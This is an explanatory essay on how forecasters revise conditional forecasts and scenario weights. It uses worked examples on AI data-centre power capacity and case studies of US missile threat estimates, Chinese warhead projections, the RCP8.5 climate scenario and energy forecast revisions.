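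The absence of orders would also have been evidence. The likelihood ratio would have been 40% to 80%, or one half, and the mean would have dropped to 137.5 GW. Before the order figures come out, the forecaster gives a 36% chance to the high figure and a 64% chance to the low one. The average of the two possible means, weighted by these chances, is 160 GW, her current forecast. If she could predict that new evidence would raise her forecast on average, she should raise it already. This is why statisticians can test a series of revisions for unused information.

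A second piece of evidence with a ratio of 3 would take the odds to 6 to 1 and the mean to about 229 GW, but only if the two pieces of evidence are independent within each scenario. If a utility raises its demand forecast because it saw the same transformer orders, the forecaster has learned almost nothing new and shouldn't multiply the odds again.

The figures of 60% and 20% are judgments, since nobody can rerun the decade to measure them. A likelihood ratio of 2 instead of 3 would give a mean of 186 GW, and a ratio of 4 would give 209 GW.

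The calculation can also be run backwards, from a conclusion to the prior belief it requires. *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* (2021) describes how the statistician I. J. Good applied it to an experiment in extrasensory perception, to find what prior beliefs advocates and sceptics would have to justify. A forecaster who accepts the ratio of 3 and still thinks slow growth is as likely as fast must have started with a 75% probability of slow growth. Other forecasters can then dispute that number.

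### When the estimate within a scenario should change

Fast growth is now more likely, but the forecast *given* fast growth is still 250 GW. A conditional forecast should not change merely because its condition became more or less likely. The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, call the underlying principle *rigidity*. Under this principle, learning that A is true should not change someone's probabilities for other things given A. Richard Jeffrey extended the principle in 1965 to people who become more or less confident of A without becoming certain, which is the forecaster's situation.

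A forecaster who breaks this rule usually counts the same evidence twice. If she raises the weight on fast growth because of the transformer orders, and then raises the fast figure to 300 GW because growth looks strong, her mean becomes 233 GW instead of 200 GW.

The exception is evidence that also affects the conditional model. Suppose the forecaster learns that builders are taking much longer than expected to finish large sites. Less capacity will then be running in ten years even if growth is fast, so she cuts her fast-growth forecast to 200 GW. She leaves her slow-growth forecast at 100 GW because builders would have time to catch up. Her probability-weighted mean falls to about 167 GW.

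New evidence E can change a forecaster's estimate of an outcome y within a scenario s, such as fast growth, or it can change only the probability she gives that scenario. To tell which, she can imagine knowing for certain that growth will be fast and ask whether the evidence would still change her estimate. If it wouldn't, then P(y | s, E) = P(y | s), and she should revise only the scenario probabilities.

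Some news should change both the odds of a scenario and the forecast within it. For example, construction delays might be twice as likely under fast growth, because builders are overstretched. News of delays would then raise the odds of fast growth to 4 to 1 while lowering the fast-growth forecast to 200 GW. The mean forecast would be 180 GW. In the worked example, by contrast, the delays are equally likely in both scenarios.

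The rule is also harder to apply when a scenario covers a wide range of futures. If "fast" means anything above 20% a year, then orders that favour fast growth over slow probably also favour 40% a year over 20%. The forecaster can reasonably raise her figure for the fast scenario as well as its weight. With narrower scenarios, she would make the same revision by changing the weights alone.

### Adding a scenario

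The forecaster now realises that growth might stop altogether, perhaps because investors pull out. She gives this a 10% chance and expects 80 GW if it happens. To make room, she scales the other weights down to 0.3 and 0.6, and the mean falls to 158 GW. An added scenario shifts the mean by its weight times the difference between its figure and the old mean, here by 0.1 × (80 − 166.7), or about −9 GW. *Monetary Policy, Uncertainty, and Communications* (Garga, Herbst and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example in which a recession is the only risk to a baseline forecast of unemployment, so any chance of a recession puts the mean above the baseline.

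By scaling both old weights equally, the forecaster kept fast growth twice as likely as slow growth. The economists Karni and Vierø proposed keeping such ratios fixed as a general rule, which they call *reverse Bayesianism*. Steele and Stefánsson argue that the rule holds only in special cases. In one of their counterexamples, your partner tells you she has to work late, but you see her enter your best friend's house and conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests something you hadn't thought of, that they may be planning your surprise party. This makes an affair less likely relative to the two simply being friends.

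Similarly, once the data-centre forecaster has thought of investors pulling out, she may realise that speculative booms can produce a rush of transformer orders even when slow growth follows. The orders would then be weaker evidence for fast growth than she had thought, so she should lower the odds of fast growth relative to slow growth, as well as giving the new scenario some probability.

She also has to decide whether her 10% already takes the orders into account. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) points out that the beliefs people report after discovering a new possibility can reflect ordinary updating as well as the discovery itself. If 10% is what she would have said before the orders, she needs to apply Bayes' rule to all three scenarios. If the orders were as likely before a halt as under slow growth, the halt's weight falls to 6% and the mean is 162 GW. If they were as likely as under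 fast growth, its weight rises to 16% and the mean is 153 GW.

Researchers have not settled on a replacement for reverse Bayesianism. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, treats revising the list of possibilities and extending one's beliefs to the new list as separate steps. Schipper (2025) proposes a rule under which someone who lacks confidence in her original probabilities may abandon them when she becomes aware of something new. Schipper's rule seems sensible for a ten-year forecast, since a forecaster who overlooked a halt in growth may not have thought carefully about the other scenarios either.

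Adrian and colleagues offer a way to check for missing scenarios. They took the scenarios that Federal Reserve staff prepared in December 2007, just as a recession was starting, and looked for weights that would make the combined forecast resemble an independent probability distribution for economic growth. They tried two distributions, one from the New York Fed, whose staff had close contact with the banks, and one from a survey of professional forecasters. The chance that the economy would shrink was 25% in the first and only 7% in the second.

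A "credit crunch" scenario got a weight of 24% with the New York Fed's distribution but 1% with the survey's. Even the best weights could not reproduce the New York Fed's view of the bad outcomes, because the credit crunch, with growth of −0.4%, was too mild. The staff had also built every scenario with the same model, which left out fire sales and bank runs. To fix this, they would have needed a worse scenario and probably a different model to build it.

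The 24% is a scenario weight, not the probability of a credit crunch. Adrian and colleagues capped each alternative scenario's weight at the baseline's, and the credit crunch reached that cap, as did two optimistic scenarios. They say such weights are true probabilities only if all the forecasts come from one model and the scenarios cover every possibility without overlapping.

Adrian and colleagues suggest that forecasters who know their list of scenarios is incomplete, but can't say what is missing, add a wide "backstop" scenario that runs from the lowest to the highest bounds of the others. This improves coverage but doesn't explain what would cause the extra outcomes. It also can't help much if every scenario on the list is too mild. Garga and colleagues warn that people who make decisions as if they had thought of every outcome can get a false sense of precision.

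### Large revisions behind a steady headline

The forecaster started at 160 GW and ended at 158 GW:

| Stage | Slow | Fast | Halted | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 GW (0.60) | 250 GW (0.40) | – | 160 GW |
| After the transformer orders | 100 GW (0.33) | 250 GW (0.67) | – | 200 GW |
| After the construction delays | 100 GW (0.33) | 200 GW (0.67) | – | 167 GW |
| After adding a halt | 100 GW (0.30) | 200 GW (0.60) | 80 GW (0.10) | 158 GW |

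The mean fell by only 2 GW, because the weights added 40 GW while the delays removed 33 GW and the new scenario removed 9 GW. If each figure is treated as exact, the chance of more than 180 GW rose from 40% to 60%, while the chance of more than 220 GW fell from 40% to zero. The means don't show either of these changes, but a planner deciding how many power lines to build would care about both.

How much each revision contributes depends on the sequence in which the forecaster makes them. If she had learned of the delays first, they would have removed only 20 GW, because fast growth still had a weight of 0.4. The transformer orders would then have added 27 GW. Either sequence leads to 167 GW. The extra 13 GW is an interaction between the two revisions, so she should either state the sequence she used or list the interaction separately.

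A small net change in an official projection can also hide large revisions that offset each other. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026) projects the US budget over ten years on the assumption that tax and spending laws generally stay as they are. Between January 2025 and February 2026, its projection of total deficits for 2026–2035 rose by $1.4 trillion, or about 6%. The Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *The February 2026 CBO Baseline* (2026) attributes an increase of $3.4 trillion to new laws and $0.7 trillion to changes in the economic forecast. American Action Forum's *Highlights of CBO's February 2026 Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) lists technical changes as the remaining category, so these must have lowered the projection by about $2.7 trillion. The $3.4 trillion is also a net figure, combining $4.9 trillion of lost revenue and $0.7 trillion of extra interest with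 $2.2 trillion of lower spending.

### Tracing a revision to its assumptions

Economists have a more systematic way to work out which assumptions drive a forecast. They often use a *vector autoregression* (VAR), a set of equations that predicts each variable from the recent values of all the variables. With two quarters of history, a VAR is

yₜ = Φ₁yₜ₋₁ + Φ₂yₜ₋₂ + uₜ

where yₜ is the list of variables in quarter t, the Φs are tables of coefficients estimated from past data, and uₜ is whatever the equations fail to predict. To get a conditional forecast, economists fix the future path of one or more variables and calculate the most likely paths of the rest. *Conditional Forecasts in Large Bayesian VARs with Multiple Equality and Inequality Constraints* (2024) traces the method's popularity to a 1999 paper by Waggoner and Zha. It also has uses outside economics: *Taking the Highway or the Green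 Road?* (2025) forecasts temperatures given assumed paths of greenhouse-gas emissions.

Caspi and Ginker (2026), in *What Drives the Scenario?*, a Bank of Israel paper, show how to split the resulting revision among the imposed values:

revision = Σ weight × (imposed value − baseline value)

The sum has one term for each combination of variable and quarter that the scenario fixes. Each term's weight is the amount the forecast changes when that value alone rises by one unit. These weights are sensitivities, not scenario probabilities, so they can be negative and need not add up to one.

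Caspi and Ginker used a five-variable VAR to try this on a forecast of US core inflation, which excludes food and energy. Their scenario covered the 20 quarters from the start of 2016. It assumed that the credit spread, the extra interest companies pay compared with the government, would widen by about two percentage points and then gradually narrow. It also assumed that the oil price would rise to about 60% above its baseline and then fall back.

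The credit spread accounted for nearly all of the revision, and oil contributed about a tenth as much. Of the 40 imposed values, the ten most influential were all credit spreads from 2016 to 2018. When Caspi and Ginker kept only those ten and returned the other 30 to their baselines, they still reproduced about 94% of the variation in the revision. Someone using this scenario should therefore focus on the credit spread in the first few years, since the exact path of oil matters little.

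The weights used to revise a forecast depend on how the variables moved together in the past, but the same path can have different causes, with different effects on the forecast. Hauzenberger and Pfarrhofer (2026), in *Conditional projection methods for large-scale Bayesian VARs*, imposed oil-price paths based on the 2026 closure of the Strait of Hormuz on a vector autoregression with 37 US variables. When they left the cause open, the most likely explanation was an oil shock together with a boom in demand, and forecast economic growth was at first higher than without the scenario. When they attributed the whole path to a disruption of oil supply, forecast growth was up to about one percentage point lower.

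The supply-only version required an initial shock of about six standard deviations. For the most severe path, the measure of how far the required shocks depart from the normal range rose from 11 with the cause left open to 46 with supply as the only cause. A high value is a useful warning that a scenario requires shocks that are rare in the data, but it is less useful for judging whether the scenario will happen, since the strait did close.

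A capability forecaster who assumes that electricity prices double needs to include the cause, such as demand from data centres or a gas shortage, in the assumption.

### Few data and a changing structure

Caspi and Ginker had 119 quarters of data on five variables. Someone forecasting AI data centres ten years ahead may have only a decade of relevant annual data, far too little to estimate a weight for every assumption and year. But she can do a rough version of their exercise in a spreadsheet by returning each assumption to its old value, one at a time, and recording how much the forecast changes. The changes won't add up exactly if the assumptions interact, but they will show which few assumptions matter most, and she can choose signposts for those.

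The relationships in the model may also change. While the grid has spare capacity, more chips mean more running data centres. Once it is full, more chips may add almost nothing until someone builds a power plant, so a sensitivity estimated before then would be badly wrong. Caspi and Ginker suggest that a large shift in their weights after a major shock may be a sign of such a break, but an economist needs enough data from after the break to estimate the weights again. A capability forecaster usually has to reason about the bottleneck directly, and may have to change her conditional model before anything unusual appears in the totals.

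Writing down the weights and the conditional forecasts before the evidence arrives lets others check whether a forecaster revised by the right amount. Suppose a second forecaster also starts at 160 GW, with a weight of 0.6 on slow growth and 0.4 on fast growth, but expects 130 GW under slow growth and 205 GW under fast growth. The same transformer orders should move her forecast to 180 GW and the first forecaster's to 200 GW, so the starting total of 160 GW is not enough to check either revision.

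## Revisions that come from changing the assumption

A forecast can also change because the forecasters have started answering a different question. They might assume that a government has decided to build a missile instead of asking whether it will, or date the threat from the first test flight instead of from deployment. The new forecast can look far more alarming even if nobody has learned anything about the missile since the old one.

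### Missile threats to the United States, 1995 to 1999

In November 1995, US intelligence agencies forecast that no country other than the major declared nuclear powers would develop or acquire a ballistic missile able to threaten the 48 contiguous states or Canada in the next 15 years. The estimate, *Emerging Missile Threats to North America During the Next 15 Years* (CIA, 1995), is usually called NIE 95-19. The agencies assumed that export controls would keep limiting the trade in missile technology and that no country with ICBMs would sell one. They did not consider alternative political and economic futures, such as the reunification of Korea. They called foreign assistance a "wild card" that could sometimes help a country solve hard problems quickly.

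Limiting the headline forecast to 48 states made a large difference, because it left out a possible North Korean threat to Alaska and Hawaii. North Korea was developing a missile, the Taepo Dong 2, which the agencies thought could enter service between 2000 and 2005 at the earliest. They estimated its range at 4,000 to 6,000 km, and at 6,000 km it could hit parts of Alaska and the far western Hawaiian islands.

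The agencies also wrote that India, Israel and Japan could each build an ICBM in as few as five years if motivated, but were unlikely to make the investment. So the estimate already contained a forecast of the form "within five years of a decision", but only for countries friendly to the United States.

Congress's auditors complained that the agencies had stated their main judgment as a certainty, which their own caveats did not support, and had not identified their critical assumptions (GAO, 1996). The Heritage Foundation's *The Rumsfeld Commission Corrects Faulty Assessment* went further and accused the Clinton administration of framing the question to get a reassuring answer. But a review panel led by Robert Gates, a former CIA director, had agreed with the forecast and thought the case for it was even stronger than the agencies had presented.

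Congress then set up another panel, the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States, chaired by Donald Rumsfeld. The commissioners assessed the threat to all 50 states and wrote that foreign assistance "is not a wild card. It is a fact." Their *Executive Summary* (1998) concluded that North Korea and Iran could inflict major destruction on the United States within about five years of deciding to acquire the means, and Iraq within ten. The United States might not know about the decision for several of those years.

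Intelligence analysts usually measured how far a programme had come from a known starting point. The Rumsfeld Commission argued that such assessments had lagged the real programmes by two to eight years, so its members asked instead how much a country still had to do before it could fly a long-range missile. They also extrapolated beyond what the evidence firmly supported. This is a reasonable way to assess a government that hides its work, but it tends to give the earliest date at which something could happen.

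Six weeks later, on 31 August 1998, North Korea launched a Taepo Dong 1 with a third stage that American analysts had not known about. North Korea was trying to put a small satellite into orbit, but the third stage failed.

The U.S. intelligence agencies published their next full estimate, *Foreign Missile Developments and the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States*, in September 1999. They forecast that by 2015 North Korea would most likely join Russia and China in threatening the United States with ICBMs, and that Iran probably would and Iraq possibly would.

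| | 1995 estimate | Rumsfeld Commission, 1998 | 1999 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | To 2010 | About five years from a decision, whenever that comes | To 2015 |
| Territory | 48 states and Canada | 50 states | 50 states |
| Milestone | A missile a country has developed or acquired | First flight, or the ability to "inflict major destruction" | First flight test |
| Intentions | Judged for each country | Decision to build assumed | What countries "could" do, beside what they are "likely" to do |
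| North Korea | Not the 48 states | Five years from a decision | Most likely |
| Iran | Not within 15 years | Five years from a decision | Probably |
| Iraq | At least 15 years, even with foreign help | Ten years from a decision | Possibly |

### New evidence and new conditions

In *Assessing the Assessment*, Joseph Cirincione (2000), an arms-control specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, argued that the threat had hardly changed and traced almost all the difference between the 1999 estimate and its predecessors to three new standards. The agencies now emphasized what countries could do. They counted a missile that could reach any part of the 50 states, which shortens the required range by about 5,000 km, the distance from Seattle to the end of the Aleutian islands. They also dated a threat from a missile's first test instead of its deployment, which earlier estimates had placed about five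 years after the test.

Robert Walpole, who oversaw the 1999 estimate, openly described most of these changes at a hearing of the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee (2000). He added a fourth, the extension of the forecast from 2010 to 2015. He defended the new milestone by arguing that a country can threaten to use a missile after one successful test. He also denied exploiting the Aleutians, saying that the classified version gave the ranges to cities including Miami and Atlanta.

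Cirincione's argument holds up well for North Korea. If one counts Alaska and Hawaii, the 1995 estimate makes North Korea a possible threat between 2000 and 2005. Counting from the first test flight makes the date earlier still, because some analysts in 1995 thought that flight could come in 1996. According to the 1999 estimate, North Korea had demonstrated a booster of intercontinental range roughly when the agencies had predicted in 1994 that it would, though with a different rocket. The launch did provide some new evidence, mainly that North Korean engineers could make rocket stages separate in flight.

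The argument is weaker for Iran. In 1995 the agencies thought its industry and economy ruled out an ICBM within 15 years. By 1999 Iran had tested a missile with a range of 1,300 km, built with Russian help. Some analysts then thought an ICBM test was likely before 2010, while others gave a test less than an even chance by 2015. A later end date and an easier milestone explain part of this change, but the analysts also had new information about Iran.

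The forecasts for Iraq come closest to a like-for-like comparison. Both the agencies in 1995 and the Rumsfeld Commission considered an Iraq free of United Nations controls and able to get help from abroad. The agencies said Iraq would need at least 15 years to have an ICBM in service, and the commissioners said it could pose an ICBM threat within 10. Some of the gap may come from the difference between having a missile in service and posing a threat with one. The rest is a disagreement over the conditional model, specifically how fast Iraqi engineers could work.

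### What North Korea and Iran had built

The 1995 forecast came true. In November 2010 no new country had a missile that could reach the 48 states.

Greg Thielmann, a former State Department intelligence official, checked the Rumsfeld Commission's forecast in 2003, on its fifth anniversary. His *Rumsfeld Reprise?* found that none of the emerging missile states had tested a missile with even half the range of an ICBM. North Korea had not yet flown the Taepo Dong 2, which the 1999 estimate had expected it to test before the end of that year. The missile first flew in 2006 and failed within a minute.

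North Korea put a satellite into orbit in 2012 and tested its first ICBM in July 2017, so whether the 1999 forecast was right about North Korea depends on whether a satellite launcher counts as an ICBM. Iran launched a satellite in 2009 but had not tested an ICBM by 2015, so the analysts who thought a test very likely by then were wrong. The forecast for Iraq cannot be scored, because the agencies had assumed no major political change and the United States invaded in 2003.

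By 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) assessed that North Korea had ten or fewer ICBMs and had successfully tested missiles that could reach the whole United States. Experts still disagree about whether the warheads would survive re-entry, according to CBS News' *North Korea tests missile that it claims can target U.S. mainland*. Zwirko (2026), in *North Korea appears to have tested ICBM engine*, inferred from satellite images that North Korea had tested a long-range engine again in November 2026.

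Iran still has no ICBM. In 2025 the DIA assessed that Iran could use its space rockets to develop a militarily viable one by 2035 "should Tehran decide to pursue the capability". The Washington Times (2026) quoted that sentence but also said that Iran *will* field 60 long-range missiles by 2035, which drops the condition. In February 2026 President Trump said that Iran was working on missiles that would soon reach the United States. Landay, Pamuk and Slattery (2026) reported for Reuters that US intelligence had not changed its assessment, and Hindustan Times' *Can Iran's missiles reach the US and Europe?* cites sources who saw no evidence of an active ICBM programme.

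In November 2026 Iran's Revolutionary Guard announced that it had dropped its 2,000 km limit on missile range. It gave no new limit and no evidence of longer-range missiles, according to International Business Times' *Iran's Revolutionary Guard Says It Lifted Its Limits on Ballistic Missile Range* (2026). The announcement makes a decision to build an ICBM somewhat more likely, but it doesn't commit Iran to building one and gives little indication of how long the work would take.

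### Why "within five years of a decision" is hard to score

When a missile appears depends on when the government decided to build it and how long development took, but outsiders can usually observe only the missile. If none appears, either the government has not decided to build one or the work is going slowly, so Thielmann could conclude only that the Rumsfeld Commission had been wrong about intentions, speed, or both. If one does appear, a defender of the forecast can say the government made the decision five years earlier, for example in 2012 for North Korea's 2017 test.

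The commissioners made this harder by saying that Iran might already have made its decision or might still make it. Because the five years could always start later, the forecast had no end date and was as defensible in 2008 as in 1998. Governments also decide gradually. In September 1999 North Korea pledged to stop testing long-range missiles while it negotiated with the United States, and it's unclear whether such a pause should count toward the five years.

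But the commissioners wrote that North Korea and Iran both placed a high priority on threatening US territory and were pursuing missiles to do it. If that means North Korea had made the decision by 1998, it took at least 19 years to test an ICBM, and the five-year figure was badly wrong.

A planner also learns little from the five-year figure about what to expect. Suppose development takes exactly five years and there is a 10% chance each year that a government decides to start. To have a missile within 15 years, the government must decide in the first ten, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If the yearly chance of a decision is 3%, the chance of a missile within 15 years is 26%. Someone who believes the lower estimate can accept everything the Rumsfeld Commission said about engineering and still agree with the agencies' 1995 view that an ICBM is unlikely.

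### Chinese nuclear warheads

In its 2020 annual report to Congress on China's military power, the Pentagon forecast that China's stockpile of nuclear warheads would double over a decade, from the low 200s to somewhat more than 400 by 2030. In 2021 it raised the forecast for 2030 to 1,000.

Between the two forecasts, in 2021, researchers outside the government discovered three fields of new missile silos with room for up to 320 ICBMs, as Korda (2026) recounts in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*. The higher forecast also proved closer to what happened. The stockpile probably passed 600 warheads by mid-2024, according to Kuramitsu (2025) in *Pentagon Says Chinese Nuclear Arsenal Still Growing*, so China had roughly tripled it in four years.

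The Pentagon next extrapolated that China would probably have about 1,500 warheads by 2035 if it kept up its pace of modernisation. Going from 1,000 in 2030 to 1,500 in 2035 takes 100 a year, about the rate at which the stockpile had been growing. Kuramitsu dates this projection to 2023. Korda says it last appeared in the 2022 edition, and since the Pentagon released that edition at the end of November 2022, the two accounts probably refer to the same document.

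Later editions left out the figure for 2035. When reporters asked why, in December 2024, a defence official said that he still expected growth to 2035 in line with the earlier estimates, but that China might still be deciding what force it wanted by then. That uncertainty is a good reason not to extrapolate for a decade, but the missing figure does not imply a lower forecast. The Pentagon had stopped publishing a figure for 2035 before it reported any slowdown.

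In its December 2025 report, the Pentagon found that the stockpile had stayed in the low 600s through 2024 and that production had been slower than in previous years. It still kept its forecast of more than 1,000 warheads by 2030.

If "low 600s" means 620, China has to add 380 warheads after the end of 2024 to reach 1,000. That is 76 a year if "by 2030" means the start of that year and 63 a year if it means the end. The stockpile passed 600 in mid-2024 and was still in the low 600s at the end of the year, so it was growing by perhaps 40 a year or less. For the forecast to hold, growth has to pick up, but not to the earlier pace of about 100 a year. Further slow years would raise the required rate, to between 95 and 127 a year if the stockpile were still 620 at the end of 2026.

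A forecast of 1,000 therefore now depends on the assumption that production will recover, whereas it once followed from the current pace. Korda thinks the expansion of the past five years has made 1,000 increasingly plausible, but he points out that China would probably need more plutonium to keep expanding. Two new reactors could supply it. The Pentagon thought the first was probably still in testing, but recent satellite images suggest that it may be running.

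The best argument that the projections are too high is that earlier ones were. Hans Kristensen and his colleagues at the Federation of American Scientists describe two of these in their yearly survey of Chinese nuclear weapons for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. In 1984 the DIA projected that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994, and in 1999 that it might have over 460 by 2020. The Pentagon's figure for 2020 was in the low 200s. Kristensen's team also could not confirm from satellite images the Pentagon's statement that China had probably loaded more than 100 of its new silos. China's defence ministry rejects the American reports as "false narratives", but publishes no figures that anyone could check.

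Mark Schneider, a former Pentagon official, thinks the projections are much too low. *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider, 2026) quotes the commander of US nuclear forces as saying in 2025 that China had outpaced every previous American estimate. Schneider finds it implausible that China would build silos while slowing its production of warheads. He suspects Chinese disinformation, or bias among American analysts, but has no direct evidence of either.

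As part of his case, he infers at least 70 additional warheads from the difference between the federation's estimate of 30 loaded silos in early 2025 and the Pentagon's estimate of more than 100 that December. But the two organisations used different sources, so the difference may not reflect any growth between those dates. He also cites studies estimating that China's nuclear material would allow between 860 and 3,878 warheads. These studies estimate how many warheads China could build, not how many its leaders want.

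The highest forecast he reports, by the analyst Richard Fisher, is 6,328 to 8,260 warheads by 2035. China had 620 at the end of 2024, so it would have to add about 520 to 700 a year for 11 years, five to seven times its fastest recent rate. A forecaster who believes China will abandon its current path so completely should say what will cause the change.

### The retirement of the highest emissions scenario

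Climate researchers have changed an assumption that thousands of studies share. RCP8.5, published in 2011, is a greenhouse gas scenario in which the extra heat trapped by the atmosphere reaches 8.5 watts per square metre in 2100. It rests on assumptions of a large population, slow technical progress, no climate policy and an almost tenfold increase in coal use by the end of the century. A later version, SSP5-8.5, reaches the same level through rapid economic growth powered by fossil fuels.

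Many researchers called RCP8.5, a high-emissions scenario, "business as usual", and readers mistook it for a forecast. In *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020), Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued that the policies already in place pointed to about 3°C of warming by 2100, whereas RCP8.5 leads to nearly 5°C. The IPCC wrote in 2021 that the likelihood of such high emissions was low, given recent developments in the energy sector.

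Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues, who designed the scenarios for the next round of climate-model comparisons, have left out SSP5-8.5. They judged its emissions implausible because renewable energy has become cheap, many countries have adopted climate policies and recent emissions have been lower than in the scenario. Their new set still includes a high scenario, but with lower emissions than SSP5-8.5.

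This revision partly reflects new evidence, since few people in 2011 expected solar power to become as cheap as it did. It also corrects an old error. Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi argued in *Why do climate change scenarios return to coal?* (2017) that the coal-heavy scenarios relied on outdated beliefs about how much coal people could profitably mine. If they were right, the scenario was a poor guide to a world without climate policy even when it was new.

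Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended the scenario in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020). They found that total emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1% of the scenario, and that it was still the best match for emissions through mid-century under current and stated policies. Hausfather and Peters replied that the future match depended on large and very uncertain emissions from land use, and that fossil fuel emissions were heading well below the scenario. Their reply is persuasive for the later decades, when most of the scenario's coal use occurs. The 15-year match is also weak evidence, because the main scenarios had barely diverged by 2020.

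A very high emissions scenario is also useful to modellers because strong warming stands out from natural variation in the weather, so they need fewer simulations to measure how rainfall or crops respond. This is a good reason to run the experiment even if no one believes the emissions will happen.

The old studies are still largely useful as conditional forecasts. If a model run under RCP8.5 reaches 3°C in 2065, researchers can use its results for a world at 3°C and attach a later date. This works fairly well for heatwaves, which depend mostly on the current temperature, but badly for sea level, because oceans and ice sheets respond over centuries and sea level at 3°C therefore depends on how fast the world warmed.

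Studies that valued climate policy against an RCP8.5 baseline need their benefit estimates recalculated, not just their dates changed. Suppose, for illustration, that damage rises with the square of warming. Holding warming to 2°C instead of 4.5°C avoids 4.5² − 2², or about 16 units of damage. If the world would have warmed by only 3°C without the policy, the same policy avoids 5 units. A study that used the higher baseline would overstate the benefit more than threefold, even if its estimates of damage at each temperature were correct.

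## Energy forecasts revised in the same direction for years

For about two decades, the International Energy Agency (IEA) has repeatedly raised its projections of solar power. In the 1970s, forecasters cut their estimates of American electricity demand and nuclear capacity just as persistently. A long run of revisions in one direction suggests that forecasters are not using all the information they have, since anyone who notices the pattern can predict the next revision.

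### The Nordhaus test

The economist William Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, turned this idea into a statistical test. Let Fₜ be the forecast made in year t for some fixed date, and let rₜ = Fₜ − Fₜ₋₁ be the revision. The test fits the equation

rₜ = α + β rₜ₋₁ + eₜ

where eₜ is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. A forecaster who uses all her information should produce revisions for which both α and β are zero. Bakhshi, Kapetanios and Yates (2003), in *Rational expectations and fixed-event forecasts*, explain why. The error in today's forecast equals the sum of all the revisions still to come. If old revisions help to predict the coming ones, they also help to predict the error, and the forecaster could have corrected it today.

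Suppose an agency forecasts 100 GW of some technology for 2035, and raises this to 120, 136 and 149 GW in its next three editions. Each revision is 80% of the one before, so β is 0.8. If the pattern continues, the revisions will add up to 20 / (1 − 0.8), or 100 GW, so the agency should have raised its forecast straight to 200 GW when it first had reason to revise it. An efficient forecaster's numbers usually move both up and down, perhaps 100, 210, 180 and 205.

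Nordhaus tested forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and found a positive correlation between successive revisions in 50 of 51 tests. Later results are more mixed. *Analyzing Fixed-event Forecast Revisions* (Franses, Chang and McAleer, 2011) collects estimates of β that range from −0.41 for a British institute's forecasts of economic growth to 0.40 for American forecasts of the corn crop. A negative β means forecasters tend to reverse part of their last revision.

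An average of many forecasts can have a positive β even if no individual forecaster is slow to learn. In the studies that Franses and colleagues reviewed, β for growth forecasts averaged 0.09 when economists looked at each forecaster separately, but 0.31 in a study of pooled forecasts. The studies covered different countries and years, which may explain some of the gap. But if forecasters each react fully to news but in different months, their average will drift. A projection that many departments of an agency have to agree on may drift for the same reason.

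The test also needs more than one outcome. Bakhshi and colleagues point out that a single late shock can make every earlier forecast of an outcome miss in the same direction, even if the forecasters did nothing wrong. Clements (1997), in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, proposed pooling several outcomes when each has few revisions. Pooling helps less with solar power, because forecasts for 2020, 2030 and 2040 all missed the same boom.

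### Movement and uncertainty

A forecaster who gives probabilities can be checked in another way. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, proved that someone who updates correctly will, on average, change her mind exactly as much as she becomes more certain. If pₜ is her probability for an event at time t, and T is the last period, then

E[Σ (pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)²] = p₀(1 − p₀) − E[pₜ(1 − pₜ) at t = T]

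The left side is the expected *movement*, which is the expected sum of the squared changes in her probability. The right side is the expected fall in *uncertainty*. Uncertainty is highest at a probability of 50% and zero once she knows the answer.

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two coin tosses. The chance of two heads starts at 25%. If the first coin lands tails, the chance drops to zero and the movement is 0.25², or 1/16. If it lands heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to zero or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. The average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty, 0.25 × 0.75.

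They then applied the test to more than three thousand people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. These people's forecasts moved about 20% too much, whereas an agency that revises its forecasts slowly towards the truth for years moves them too little.

A forecaster who goes from 50% to certainty in ten steps of five percentage points has a movement of only 0.025, a tenth of the expected 0.25. One such path is only weak evidence that the forecaster moved too slowly. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a politician who will win unless he makes a gaffe. Each day without a gaffe should raise his chances slightly, so if he never makes one, a rational observer's forecast would climb slowly.

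Energy forecasters could make a similar excuse. If solar subsidies had a 10% chance of collapsing each year, forecasters would have been right to raise their estimates a little after every year without a collapse. But 20 such years in a row would be unlikely, with a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

The energy agencies mostly published single numbers without stating their uncertainty, so the belief-movement test can't be run on those numbers alone. For a quantity, the expected squared movement of the forecast equals the expected fall in its variance. A change of 100 GW may therefore be far too large or far too small, depending on how uncertain the forecaster was.

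### American electricity demand after 1973

Before 1973, American electricity use had grown by about 7% a year for decades, doubling roughly every ten years. Utilities planned for that growth to continue. From 1974 the National Electric Reliability Council, an industry body, combined their ten-year forecasts each year. The combined forecast of annual growth fell from about 7.5% in 1974 to about 5% in 1978 and about 3% in 1982. Actual electricity sales grew by about 2.3% a year from 1973 to 1983, a total rise of about a quarter.

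The utilities' largest mistake was to leave out the price. Electricity had been getting cheaper for most of the century, so extending the trend in demand also assumed that prices would keep falling. Instead, the average price rose from about 2 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1973 to about 6 cents in 1982. Consumer prices slightly more than doubled over the same period, so electricity became about 40% more expensive in real terms.

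Suppose that a 1% increase in price cuts demand by 0.7% and that the whole effect arrives within the decade. A 40% price increase then cuts demand by about 21%. The forecast doubling becomes a rise of about 58%, which closes a little over half of the gap between forecast and actual demand. Slower economic growth explains much of the rest, since the economy grew by a little over 2% a year in that decade, down from about 4% in the decade before. Unlike the missing price response, which was a fault in the model, this part of the error came from a failed assumption.

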